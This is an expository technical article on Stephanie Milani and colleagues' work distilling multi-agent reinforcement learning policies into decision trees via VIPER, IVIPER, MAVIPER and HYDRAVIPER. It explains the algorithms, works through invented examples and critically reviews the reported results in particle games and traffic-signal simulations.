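# Stephanie Milani's work on decision-tree policies for multi-agent reinforcement learning

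## Turning one agent's neural policy into a decision tree

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's reward can depend on what the others do. Researchers have tried it on traffic signals, train scheduling and cyber defense. The best-performing agents use neural networks with thousands to millions of parameters, and nobody can check such a network line by line before deploying it. One response is distillation, which uses the network as a teacher and trains a much simpler model to reproduce its behavior. Stephanie Milani and coauthors distill the networks into decision trees, which are flowcharts of threshold tests that a person can follow from top to bottom.

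Milani completed a PhD in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 under Fei Fang, a coauthor on all the tree papers. NYU Courant's *Rethinking AI Agents* (2026), a notice for a February talk, lists Milani as an assistant professor and faculty fellow at New York University's Courant Institute. On a personal web page, Milani announced a move to the computer science department at Johns Hopkins University during 2026. The work on trees began with *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), written with Nicholay Topin, Fang and Manuela Veloso, which trains a tree without an expert to copy. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended distillation to teams of agents, and *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) made it more efficient with an algorithm called HYDRAVIPER. Milani's CV (2024) also lists PASTEL, a method for fitting trees to human preferences.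 The team methods extend VIPER, a 2018 algorithm for a single agent.

### Policies, games and values

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The standard model of several agents acting together is the Markov game. At each step, the environment is in some state *s*, and each agent receives a private observation, a list of numbers with partial information about that state. The agents all act at once. The state and their joint action then determine the probability of each possible next state, and each agent receives a reward. Each agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. With one agent, the Markov game reduces to the Markov decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning.

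Two quantities measure how well an agent can expect to do. The value Vᵢ(s) is the total future reward agent *i* expects from state *s* if everyone follows their current policy. The Q-value is the same expectation after a particular joint action:

Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = rᵢ + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) Vᵢ(s′)

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The difference between two actions' Q-values in a state is the expected return lost by choosing the worse action there.

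Many MARL algorithms learn Q-values through centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, each agent has a policy network and a critic. The critic estimates the Q-value from the observations and actions of all the agents. The policy network takes in only the agent's own observation, and it alone runs after training. The critic needs the other agents' information because they are learning too, so the same action in the same state can succeed early in training and fail later, for reasons an agent can't identify from its own observations. The critic is also useful for distillation because it can estimate how much each decision matters.

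### Decision-tree policies and three senses of "interpretable"

A decision-tree policy chooses an action through a series of tests. Each internal node compares one feature of the observation with a cutoff ("is the landmark more than 0.3 units to the left?"), the answer determines the next branch, and the leaf at the end gives the action. Milani and colleagues show a tree of depth two, meaning at most two tests before a leaf, for a game in which agents must spread out over landmarks. It reproduces the neural expert's tendency to head for one particular landmark.

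Milani and colleagues call small trees interpretable in three senses that go back to Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if "a human can reasonably inspect the entire model at once" (*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, 2026) and work out its output for a given input. It is decomposable if each part makes sense separately. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds that the inputs must be readable too, so a tree that splits on the brightness of single pixels would fail. Lipton applies the third term, algorithmic transparency, to the training algorithm, while Milani and colleagues take it to mean being verifiable. The second meaning suits distilled trees better because their training labels come from a neural network that remains opaque.

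How easily a person can understand a tree depends on its size. A tree of depth *d* can have up to 2ᵈ leaves, which is 4 at depth two and 64 at depth six, the depth limit in Milani and colleagues' experiments. Other researchers use much deeper trees. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), each agent's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. A person could trace any single decision through the depth-15 tree in 15 tests or fewer, but could hardly keep the whole policy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the same objection to VIPER, whose trees always give a rule for each action but can grow too deep for anyone to simulate.

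### Why copying the expert's actions fails

The obvious way to build a tree is behavioral cloning, which means recording each observation with the action the network chose and fitting a tree to these pairs by supervised learning. The recordings cover only states the network reaches, just as a good driver who never leaves the lane provides no examples of steering back from the shoulder. The tree will eventually make a mistake that leads to a state the network never reached. It has no training data for that state, so it makes more mistakes.

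Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how quickly a copy's errors can compound. If the copy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and an episode lasts T steps, it would make about Tε errors per episode without compounding. The worst case is T²ε, since there are T chances to make a first mistake and each can cause errors in up to T later steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and episodes of 100 steps, the copy would make 0.1 mistakes per episode without compounding and 10 in the worst case. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, so better analysis cannot remove it and the training data have to change.

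Ross and colleagues developed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that also trains the student on states it reaches itself. In the first round, the expert plays and the student learns from the recordings. In later rounds, the student plays, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the student reached. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones and trains a new student on the whole collection. The data now includes the driver's moments on the shoulder, each with the expert's action for getting back on the road. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the method as behavioral cloning with an interactive data-collection loop. DAgger needs an expert that can say what it would do in any state the student reaches, which is hard for a person but easy for a trained network.

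DAgger also guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of the students does worse than the expert by at most about uTε. Here ε is now the error rate on states the students visit, and *u* is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. When a mistake is unrecoverable, *u* can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. This can happen in cart-pole, a standard test in which a moving cart must keep a pole balanced, because letting the pole fall can forfeit all the remaining reward.

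### VIPER

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. A neural expert can offer more than its preferred action, though, because its Q-values also indicate how costly the alternatives are. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used this information to build VIPER, which works as follows:

1. Run the current tree in the environment and record the states it visits. In the first round there is no tree, so the expert plays.
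2. Label each state with the action the expert would take there.
3. Add the labeled states to the dataset from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the dataset, choosing each state with probability proportional to a weight w(s).
5. Fit a tree to the new set with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree from the root and picks, at each node, the feature and cutoff that best separate the labels.
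6. Repeat with the new tree. After the last round, compare all the trees on validation data and keep the best, which need not be the most recent.

Apart from the choice of a tree as the student, only step 4 departs from DAgger. The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

or the value of following the expert minus the value of the worst available action. Take two invented states with three actions each. In the first the Q-values are 10, 9 and 9. The expert takes the action worth 10, the worst alternative is worth 9, and the weight is 1. In the second the Q-values are 10, 2 and 0, so the weight is 10, and VIPER draws this state ten times as often as the first. Now suppose the dataset holds 90 states of the first kind and 10 of the second. After resampling, the second kind makes up about 53% of the training set (100 parts in 190) where it used to be 10%. A small tree has few tests to spend, and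 CART will now tend to spend them where an error is expensive.

The formula comes from an exact relation. Bastani and colleagues prove that the total reward the tree loses compared with the expert equals the expected sum, over the states the tree visits in an episode, of V(s) minus the Q-value of the action the tree chooses. That action isn't known before the tree is fitted, so VIPER uses the Q-value of the worst action instead. This makes the weight somewhat crude, because a state with Q-values of 10, 10 and 0 also gets a weight of 10, and a tree that picks the second action there counts as making a grave error even though it loses nothing.

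Bastani and colleagues use an artificial corridor to show how badly plain accuracy can mislead. The expert walks left and, just before the end, steps down to collect a large prize. A slightly smaller prize lies at the far right. Suppose the student can learn only "always go left" or "always go right". Going left matches the expert everywhere except at the turn but earns nothing, while going right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing with the expert almost everywhere. A learner that counts disagreements therefore picks left, even though it would earn far more by counting lost reward and picking right.

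For an idealized version of the algorithm, Bastani and colleagues prove a bound without the factor *u*, so the loss stays proportional to T if the student is accurate on the critical states. Chen and colleagues cite DAgger's guarantee when they introduce VIPER, but neither proof strictly covers trees because both require a learner with properties that tree-fitting lacks. Bastani and colleagues call their use of CART a heuristic, so the case for VIPER is mostly empirical.

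On the Atari game Pong, with the ball and paddle positions given as numbers instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to match the neural expert's perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. This comparison isolates the effect of the weighting fairly well, though it covers only one game. Tree size varied widely with the task. A tree with one test and two leaves balanced the cart-pole perfectly, while the tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly below its expert (4,014 points against 4,189).

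Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that software could verify, not ones that people could read, and their 769-node tree is hard to follow. In a simplified Pong, they used a solver to search for ways a 31-node tree could lose. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss. They added one test at the top of the tree, ran the solver again and proved that the repaired policy never loses. Each check took under five seconds. Milani and colleagues adopted the algorithm to produce trees that people can read, which is why they cap the depth.

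VIPER also requires Q-values from the expert, but some networks output only action probabilities. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability as its Q-value, so the weight reflects how strongly the expert prefers one action over another. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), the baseline labeled VIPER instead uses the margin between the expert's two highest action scores. Results labeled VIPER therefore don't always use the same weighting, and the difference can be large. If the scores were 10, 10 and 0, the margin would be zero and the state would drop out of training, while the original formula would give it a weight of 10.

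With several agents, the formula becomes ambiguous. A Q-value in a Markov game depends on every agent's actions, so computing the worst case for one agent requires an assumption about the others. They could act like their neural experts, act like the trees that will replace those experts, or fail at the same time as that agent. IVIPER, MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER each make a different assumption.

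## Extracting trees for agents that must coordinate

IVIPER, MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER all keep VIPER's loop of playing, labeling, resampling and fitting. They differ at four steps of the loop.

| Step | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | One tree plays among experts | All the trees play together | All the trees play together, and the number of rollouts varies by round |
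| Weighting states | Cost of the agent's worst action if the others act like experts | The same cost, averaged over the others' possible actions | Cost of the team's worst joint action |
| Growing trees | Each tree alone | All trees in turn, one level at a time | Each tree alone, on a training set the team shares |
| Picking the result | Best tree for each agent, tested among experts | Best complete set of trees | Best set for each team, found with a bandit rule |

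### Training each tree among experts

IVIPER runs VIPER once for each agent. While it works on agent *i*, that agent plays with its latest tree and everyone else plays with their neural experts, so the other agents are in effect part of the environment. Only agent *i*'s actions need new labels, since the others already do what their experts would do. The dataset still stores every agent's observations and expert actions for the centralized critic. The weight is

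wᵢ(x) = Vᵢ(x) − min over aᵢ of Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, e₋ᵢ)

where x is the observations of all the agents and e₋ᵢ is the expert actions of everyone except agent *i*. Some MARL algorithms learn Q-values that depend only on an agent's own observation and action, and for those IVIPER uses VIPER's formula unchanged. After the last round, it tests each agent's candidate trees among experts and keeps the best one. No tree ever meets another tree, so a computer can train them all in parallel.

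Milani and colleagues recommend this procedure in two cases. The first is when only one agent needs a readable policy, for example when a city wants to inspect the controller at one intersection and keep the neural networks at neighboring intersections. Training conditions then match deployment conditions exactly. The second is when the agents don't need to coordinate, so one agent's mistakes do little to change what the others should do.

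When every agent gets a shallow tree, each tree will usually choose wrong actions in some states. These errors lead the team into states that were not in the other trees' training data. Behavioral cloning has the same problem, except that here teammates cause the drift. Small trees can also duplicate each other's work. Suppose two defenders guard two targets, and each tree has only enough tests to track one target well. Both trees may track the same target, because in training each had an expert partner to cover the other one.

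### Weighting states when teammates can err

MAVIPER collects its data by running all the trees from the previous round together, so the dataset includes states that follow from several agents' mistakes. The experts label every agent's action in those states. MAVIPER then computes a separate weight for each agent:

wᵢ(x) = average over a₋ᵢ of [ Qᵢ(x, eᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − min over aᵢ of Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ]

For each combination of actions a₋ᵢ that the other agents might take, the bracket compares agent *i*'s expert action eᵢ with its worst action. Milani and colleagues take the expectation over all these combinations. They don't give the probabilities, but they also call the expectation an average over all actions, which suggests that they weight the combinations equally.

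Chen and colleagues replaced the individual weights with one weight for the whole team in HYDRAVIPER:

w(x) = Q̄(x, e) − min over a_T of Q̄(x, a_T, e₋T)

Q̄ is the mean of the team members' Q-values, e is the expert actions of all agents, a_T is a joint action of the team, and e₋T is the expert actions of any opponents. The formula measures how much the team would lose if its members chose the worst combination of actions.

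An invented example with two robots shows how much the choice of formula matters. Each robot has two actions, and they share the same Q-values. In the doorway state, the Q-value is 10 if the robots take different doorways and 0 if they collide. The experts send robot 1 left and robot 2 right. In the alarm state, the Q-value is 10 if at least one robot responds to the alarm and 0 if both ignore it. Both experts respond.

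IVIPER gives the doorway state a weight of 10 for robot 1, because going right would cause a collision with an expert partner. It gives the alarm state a weight of 0, because an expert partner always responds and robot 1 can do no harm. MAVIPER takes the difference in value between robot 1's expert action and its worst action, and averages it over both of the partner's actions. In the doorway state, the difference is 10 if the partner goes right and 0 if the partner goes left, since the expert action is then the worst one, so the average is 5. In the alarm state, the difference is 0 if the partner responds and 10 if it doesn't, so the average is again 5. HYDRAVIPER gives both states a weight of 10, because in each of them some joint action loses the team the full 10.

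IVIPER therefore never samples the alarm state, and how its trees act there depends on splits chosen for other states. Both trees could ignore the alarm without doing any worse when IVIPER tests each one separately among experts. The difference between MAVIPER's 5s and HYDRAVIPER's 10s doesn't affect resampling, which depends only on the ratio between states. If the two states are equally common in the data, both methods sample them equally often.

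The two methods differ in states where only one robot's action matters. Suppose robot 1 must close a valve that robot 2 can't reach, and the Q-value is 10 if robot 1 closes it and 0 if it doesn't.

| State | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway, either robot | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Alarm, either robot | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Valve, robot 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Valve, robot 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

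HYDRAVIPER's single team weight also puts the valve state into robot 2's training set. If all three states are equally common, a third of that set trains robot 2 to copy a choice that has no effect. In a small tree, fitting those examples could use up tests that the robot needs elsewhere.

Neither method's assumption is realistic, because trees that imitate experts reasonably well don't act at random and rarely all fail in the worst way at once. If the partner's tree agreed with its expert 90% of the time, an average weighted by that rate would give the doorway state a weight of 9 and the alarm state a weight of 1. IVIPER's 10 and 0 are closer to these weights than MAVIPER's 5 and 5, but a weight of 1 would keep the alarm state in the training set, while IVIPER's 0 removes it. The two newer formulas also rely on Q-values for joint actions that the experts rarely take, where the critic probably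 has less data and larger errors.

When a team faces agents with other goals, Milani and colleagues' MAVIPER formula averages over the actions of everyone outside the team, but it doesn't specify the teammates' actions, which the critic also needs. If the teammates take their expert actions, the alarm state's weight goes back to zero. HYDRAVIPER's formula explicitly varies the whole team's actions and keeps the opponents' actions fixed at their experts' choices.

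### Growing the trees together or apart

IVIPER and HYDRAVIPER use CART to build a complete tree from each agent's training set. MAVIPER instead adds one level to each agent's tree in turn until every tree reaches the depth limit. If it completed one tree first, the other trees would have to adapt to whatever policy that tree had learned.

Zhang (2024), in *Advancing Sample Efficiency and Explainability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a prediction module lets MAVIPER take the current status of the other trees into account. Since those trees are unfinished, the module has to estimate how they will turn out. Before adding a level to an agent's tree, MAVIPER does the following for each data point in that agent's training set:

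1. Follow the data point down every agent's unfinished tree to the leaf where it currently ends up.
2. Fit a provisional full tree to the training data at that leaf, and use it to forecast the agent's action.
3. Count the forecasts that match the experts' actions.
4. Drop the data point if fewer than N−1 forecasts are correct, where N is the number of agents.

MAVIPER then picks the next tests from the remaining data. The reasoning is that one agent's correct action may help little if its teammates choose the wrong actions in the same state, so a small tree should use its tests on states where the whole team can act correctly. To save time, the program caches the provisional trees and makes the forecasts in batches.

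The threshold of N−1 correct forecasts allows one to be wrong, so with two agents, MAVIPER drops a data point only when both forecasts are wrong. The count in Milani and colleagues' pseudocode includes the agent whose tree is growing, but their text describes the module as predicting what the *other* trees will do. If only the others counted, N−1 would require every teammate's forecast to be correct, which is a much stricter filter. In games with opponents, MAVIPER makes forecasts only for members of the same team.

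The filter can drop a state that the weights emphasize. In the alarm state, the only bad outcome is that both robots ignore the alarm, but with two agents, MAVIPER drops a state when both forecasts are wrong. The provisional trees train on the alarm state, so both will get it wrong only if other states at the same leaves outweigh it. If that happens, MAVIPER drops the state for the rest of the round. The state can return in the next round because MAVIPER resamples from the full dataset.

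HYDRAVIPER has no prediction step. Each tree learns from its own agent's observations and expert actions, and the trees are coordinated only by their focus on the same states. This makes the method much simpler, and Chen and colleagues note that it also works with learners other than CART, such as random forests. The drawback is that each tree is trained without regard to what its partners' trees can represent. The two defenders from earlier would train on the same critical moments, but nothing in the fitting step stops both from tracking the same target.

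### Spending a limited number of rollouts

Rollouts can take a lot of computation, especially in detailed traffic simulators. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, IVIPER and MAVIPER ran for 100 rounds with a fixed number of rollouts in each. In simple two-dimensional games, each round used 50 rollouts for training and 50 for validating the resulting trees, for a total of 5,000 of each. In traffic simulations, each round used 10 of each, for a total of 1,000 of each. HYDRAVIPER takes the two totals as budgets and allocates the rollouts itself. Chen and colleagues also tested it with lower budgets of 500 training and 1,500 validation rollouts in the games, and 100 of each in traffic.

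For training, they wanted to save rollouts for later rounds, when the trees act more like the final ones. The rule starts from the observation that some states have a weight of practically zero, so resampling almost never picks them. Chen and colleagues prove that a state with zero weight in one round has zero weight in every later round. The proof is short: the weight depends only on the state and on the experts' Q-values, and neither changes. HYDRAVIPER therefore treats these states as lost data and collects enough new rollouts to replace them:

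K = min over teams of ⌈ (number of stored states with weight at most ε) / T ⌉

Here T is the number of steps in a rollout, ε is a small threshold, and the brackets mean rounding up. The next round uses K rollouts, up to the usual maximum of 50 or 10. Collection stops once the budget runs out.

Suppose a fifth of all states fall below the threshold and each rollout has 25 steps. The experts' 50 rollouts in the first round yield 1,250 states, of which 250 are negligible, so the second round gets 10 rollouts. The dataset then has 1,500 states, 300 of them negligible, which gives 12 rollouts in the third round and 15 in the fourth. The number of rollouts keeps growing because the negligible states stay in the dataset and HYDRAVIPER counts them again each round. With a budget of 500, collection in this example ends after round 16, and the other 84 rounds draw new training sets from the same data.

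The timing of the rollouts therefore depends heavily on ε and the environment. With few negligible states, HYDRAVIPER would spread its rollouts thinly over many rounds. If one team had no negligible states after the first round, K would be zero and the trees would learn only from states the experts visited, which is the weakness of behavioral cloning.

The validation budget goes toward choosing among the 100 sets of trees that the rounds produce. Testing every set equally often would waste rollouts on sets that are clearly bad. Chen and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each set of trees is one machine, and each rollout is one play with a noisy payoff. HYDRAVIPER first tests every set ⌈2 ln B⌉ times, where B is the validation budget. It then gives each further rollout to the set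 with the highest value of

μ̂ₘ + √(c ln B / nₘ)

where μ̂ₘ is the average return of set *m* so far, nₘ is the number of rollouts it has had, and c is a constant. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as a set gets more rollouts. Take B = 5,000 and c = 4, the default. A set with an average of −6.0 after 18 rollouts has a bonus of about 1.38 and a total of −4.62. A set with an average of −5.5 after 100 rollouts has a bonus of 0.58 and a total of −4.92. The next rollout goes to the set with the worse average, because 18 rollouts are too few to rule it out.

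In theory, the rule needs a much larger constant. To keep the probability of overestimating a set by more than its bonus to at most B⁻⁴, c must be twice the square of the range of possible returns. That makes c about 220 in the game where three agents spread out over landmarks. With c = 4 and B = 5,000, the same bound only limits this probability to 54%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the typical range of returns matters more in practice than the possible range, because the agents are already trained. That seems reasonable, but it makes the rule a heuristic.

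The initial tests are a bigger problem at small budgets. With B = 5,000, they take 18 rollouts for each of 100 sets, or 1,800 in total, which leaves 3,200 for the bandit rule. With B = 1,500, they take 15 per set, which uses the whole budget, so every set gets the same number of tests. With the traffic budgets of 1,000 and 100, the formula gives 1,400 and 1,000 initial rollouts, more than the budgets allow. The traffic experiments must therefore have departed from the published procedure in a way that Chen and colleagues don't describe.

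### Dividing a large team

To compute HYDRAVIPER's team weight, the program has to find the worst joint action by checking every combination of the team members' actions, and the number of combinations multiplies with each new member. Ten agents with four actions each have more than a million combinations. Chen and colleagues' largest environment, a road corridor in the German city of Ingolstadt with seven signalized intersections, has 1,944. Splitting its seven agents into two clusters, one with 72 combinations and the other with 27, reduced the number to check for each state to 99.

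To form the clusters, HYDRAVIPER builds a graph with one node per agent and links each pair of agents with a strength of 1 divided by the distance between them. METIS, a standard graph-partitioning algorithm, then divides the graph into a chosen number of clusters of about equal size, cutting as little total link strength as possible. Without the size requirement, the cut with the least total link strength might separate a single agent and leave the rest in one large cluster, which would save little.

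The distance can come from the environment. In a game with fixed teams, teammates are at distance 1 and opponents are infinitely far apart. On a road network, neighboring intersections are at distance 1. Chen and colleagues also define a distance that needs no map, based on how much agent *i* can affect agent *j*'s Q-value:

δᵢⱼ = Qⱼ(x, e) − min over aᵢ of Qⱼ(x, aᵢ, e₋ᵢ)

The distance between two agents is the average of 2 / (δᵢⱼ + δⱼᵢ) over a set of recorded states, so agents with a large influence on each other count as close. The sum doesn't show any imbalance between the two influences. If one intersection sends traffic to another but receives none from it, the pair gets the same distance as two intersections that each affect the other half as much.

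This measure changes one agent's action at a time while all the others act as experts, so, like IVIPER, it misses dangers that arise only when several agents err at once. In the alarm state, neither robot can lower the other's Q-value alone, so both influences are zero. Agents that mostly share such states would look unrelated and could end up in different clusters, even though the team loses everything if they fail together. HYDRAVIPER would then miss the danger entirely, because it assumes expert play from every agent outside a cluster, both when it computes the weights and when it tests the finished trees.

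## How well the trees performed

Milani and colleagues first tested IVIPER and MAVIPER in 2022, on three games from the multi-agent particle world, a set of simple two-dimensional simulations:

- In physical deception, two defenders guard two targets against one adversary. The defenders know which target is the true one, and the adversary doesn't. The defenders succeed if they split up and cover both targets, and the adversary succeeds if it reaches the true one.
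- In cooperative navigation, three agents spread out over three targets and try not to collide. The score adds up each target's distance from its nearest agent, so lower is better.
- In predator-prey, two slow predators chase two faster prey around two obstacles, and the score is the number of collisions between them. The agents mostly observe the direction of the others and not their distance.

The neural experts were trained with MADDPG, a MARL algorithm with a centralized critic. Each method was used to train trees with a maximum depth of two, four or six, and training was repeated ten times with different random seeds. The resulting policies played 100 episodes of 25 steps.

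The two baselines were a plain imitation tree, trained by behavioral cloning, and fitted Q-iteration, which has no expert to copy. Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly fits a tree to estimates of the Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. This method was a weak baseline, partly because it had to sort continuous observations into ten bins, and Milani and colleagues concede that better bins might have helped. The plain imitation tree is the more informative comparison.

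### One tree among experts, or a whole team of trees

The individual performance ratio is a team's performance when one member uses a tree and everyone else uses an expert policy, divided by its performance with experts only. At depth 6, MAVIPER's ratio was above 0.75 in all three games. IVIPER's was too, except for the adversary in physical deception. The methods did about equally well on this measure in cooperative navigation.

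Trees can have good individual ratios and still perform badly as a team. If two trees both track the true target, each can do well with an expert partner that covers the other target, but together they fail every time.

The joint performance ratio reveals this because every team member uses a tree. Against a neural adversary, the neural defenders covered both targets in 90% of episodes. With trees of depth 4, MAVIPER's defenders did so in 76%, IVIPER's in 32% and plain imitation's in 26%, which gives joint ratios of about 0.84, 0.36 and 0.29. IVIPER's two defenders had both learned to rely mostly on the position of the true target.

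Cooperative navigation gave a similar result. MAVIPER's teams did significantly better than all the others at every depth, even though single trees from each method had performed about equally. IVIPER's teams beat plain imitation only at depth 2. In predator-prey, MAVIPER did significantly better than IVIPER in only two of the six comparisons (prey at depth 2 and predators at depth 4), and the other four showed no significant difference.

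Milani and colleagues also removed parts of MAVIPER to see which ones mattered, testing only the defenders in physical deception at depth 4. The team did worse without the forecasts of the other trees, and also with IVIPER's weights in place of MAVIPER's. Both changes hurt the joint ratio more than the individual one, as expected if the two parts help with coordination.

### Playing against other opponents

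In the two games with opponents, each team of depth-4 trees also played against five kinds of opponent: trees from each of the four methods, and the neural experts. These are the averages over the five:

| | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Plain imitation | Fitted Q-iteration | Neural expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders' success rate | 77% | 33% | 23% | 0.4% | 89% |
| Adversary's success rate | 42% | 41% | 42% | 7% | 69% |
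| Collisions, as predators (higher is better) | 2.51 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 0.26 | 3.90 |
| Collisions, as prey (lower is better) | 1.76 | 2.16 | 2.36 | 2.40 | 1.11 |

MAVIPER's defenders did far better than the other trees, but their success rate stayed between 76% and 79% whoever the adversary was. Because the opponent hardly affected the score, the result is limited evidence of robustness. The opponent mattered a lot in predator-prey, where MAVIPER's predators averaged 3.49 collisions against IVIPER's prey and 1.37 against neural prey. Neural predators averaged 2.54 against the same neural prey, so MAVIPER's team kept only about 54% of expert performance in that matchup.

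For the lone adversary, plain imitation did as well as MAVIPER. An adversary has no teammates, so MAVIPER and IVIPER are effectively the same method in this role and should tie. Milani and colleagues suggest that the adversary's strategy may be simple enough for plain imitation to capture, but the scores support a different explanation. An adversary that picked a target at random and always reached it would succeed half the time, and no tree succeeded more than 46% of the time against any defenders. The neural adversary succeeded in 58% to 77% of episodes, so it must have inferred something from how the defenders moved. The trees seem to have lost that part of the strategy, and Milani and colleagues also say that adversaries may need a more complex representation to capture it.

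Milani and colleagues also ran a harder test, pitting the trees against opponents trained specifically to beat them. In physical deception, they froze one side's policies, trained a new neural opponent against them with MADDPG, and measured how much more it scored than the old one, a gain they call exploitability. MAVIPER's defenders were the least exploitable at all three tree depths. Among adversaries, plain imitation did best, followed by IVIPER and MAVIPER, which were about equal. The measured gains are lower bounds, since training may not find the best possible opponent.

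### When reward and success rate disagree

Besides success rates, distances and collisions, Milani and colleagues scored the trees by reward, which MADDPG trains the experts to maximize. MAVIPER's lead in physical deception was smaller on this measure. For a single defender among experts, MAVIPER and IVIPER clearly beat both baselines only at depth 2. Plain imitation matched them at depth 4 and earned significantly more than any other method at depth 6. For whole teams, MAVIPER had the highest success rate at every depth, but it led on reward only at depths 2 and 4, and IVIPER and plain imitation matched it at depth 6.

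Milani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the adversary, whose performance partly determines the defenders' reward. The defenders receive more reward when the nearest of them is close to the true target and when the adversary is far from it. Only one defender needs to be near the true target, and covering the second target increases the reward only if it misleads the adversary, which it rarely did. The neural adversary reached the true target in 71% of episodes against MAVIPER's defenders and in 77% against those from IVIPER or plain imitation. Two defenders who both cover the true target can therefore receive nearly as much reward as a well-coordinated pair without ever succeeding.

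The success rate is a good measure of whether the defenders split up to cover both targets, but a poor one of whether they kept the adversary away from the true target. In one set of episodes, MAVIPER's defenders covered both targets 76% of the time and the neural adversary reached the true target 71% of the time, so both sides succeeded in at least 47% of the episodes.

The sizes of the reward differences are also uncertain. Because rewards can be negative, Milani and colleagues replaced the plain ratio with ||A| − |B|| / A, which they describe as how much more or less B is than A. With A = 8, this formula gives 0.25 for both B = 6 and B = 10, so a worse policy and a better one can get the same value. They treat higher values as better, so the published plots probably use a different calculation.

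### The 2025 retest

Chen and colleagues compared the methods again in 2025 and added HYDRAVIPER. The retest wasn't independent, since Milani, Zhang and Fang worked on both papers. It kept physical deception and cooperative navigation, dropped predator-prey, and added two simulated road corridors in German cities, where each agent controls the signals at one intersection. The Cologne corridor has three intersections and 4,494 vehicles in a morning rush hour, and the larger Ingolstadt corridor has 3,031 vehicles in an afternoon one. The traffic experts came from MPLight, a reinforcement learning algorithm for signal control.

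All trees had a maximum depth of 4, and each method ran ten times. The table gives means with 95% confidence intervals. The low budget is a fifth of the usual number of rollouts in the games and a tenth in traffic.

| | Neural expert | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER, low budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation: penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 ± 1.7 | 160.9 ± 4.3 | 144.4 ± 2.1 | 144.5 ± 2.7 | 144.8 ± 2.1 |
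| Runtime in seconds | – | 2,445 | 21,189 | 206 | 181 |
| Physical deception: defenders' reward (higher is better) | 8.2 ± 0.5 | 6.9 ± 0.5 | 7.7 ± 0.8 | 7.7 ± 0.5 | 7.1 ± 0.8 |
| Runtime in seconds | – | 2,017 | 11,782 | 1,174 | 388 |
| Cologne: queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 ± 2.5 | 22.1 ± 2.9 | 25.9 ± 5.2 | 16.7 ± 1.5 | 18.8 ± 3.7 |
| Runtime in seconds | – | 33,841 | 37,504 | 13,652 | 1,865 |
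| Ingolstadt: queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 ± 1.1 | 21.5 ± 2.1 | 24.3 ± 2.5 | 19.8 ± 1.5 | 21.9 ± 1.6 |
| Runtime in seconds | – | 75,928 | 58,676 | 11,264 | 6,462 |

In cooperative navigation, HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER's performance with about three and a half minutes of training, compared with almost six hours for MAVIPER. Both had a penalty about 18% higher than the expert's, while IVIPER's was 31% higher. HYDRAVIPER grows each tree separately and makes no forecasts, so this score didn't require MAVIPER's slow joint training. This doesn't contradict the 2022 finding that forecasts help, because that test removed them from MAVIPER, which weights states differently, and measured success in physical deception.

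In physical deception, neither MAVIPER nor HYDRAVIPER clearly beat IVIPER, and the confidence intervals overlap. In the 2022 results, by contrast, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded 77% of the time and IVIPER's 33%. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear difference to the game's randomness. Their choice of measure is probably another reason, because they scored the defenders by reward, which barely penalizes two defenders for tracking the same target. They don't report success rates, so it isn't known whether HYDRAVIPER's defenders split up as reliably as MAVIPER's.

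On both road corridors, HYDRAVIPER had the shortest queues of the three methods and MAVIPER the longest. HYDRAVIPER's average queue was also shorter than the expert's, although the difference was clear only in Ingolstadt and the intervals overlapped in Cologne. HYDRAVIPER can outperform the expert it imitates because it picks its final trees from 100 candidate sets by how well they perform, not by how closely they match the expert, so it can keep a set whose deviations happen to help. The expert's policy also seems to have had room for improvement in Ingolstadt, since IVIPER's average queue was shorter than the expert's too.

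Chen and colleagues say MAVIPER failed to coordinate the intersections but don't explain why. One possible cause is the filter that drops a state when more than one forecast is wrong. If each forecast were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the filter would drop about 10% of states with three agents and 42% with seven. The filter can't fully explain the failure, because MAVIPER also did worst in Cologne, which has only three agents.

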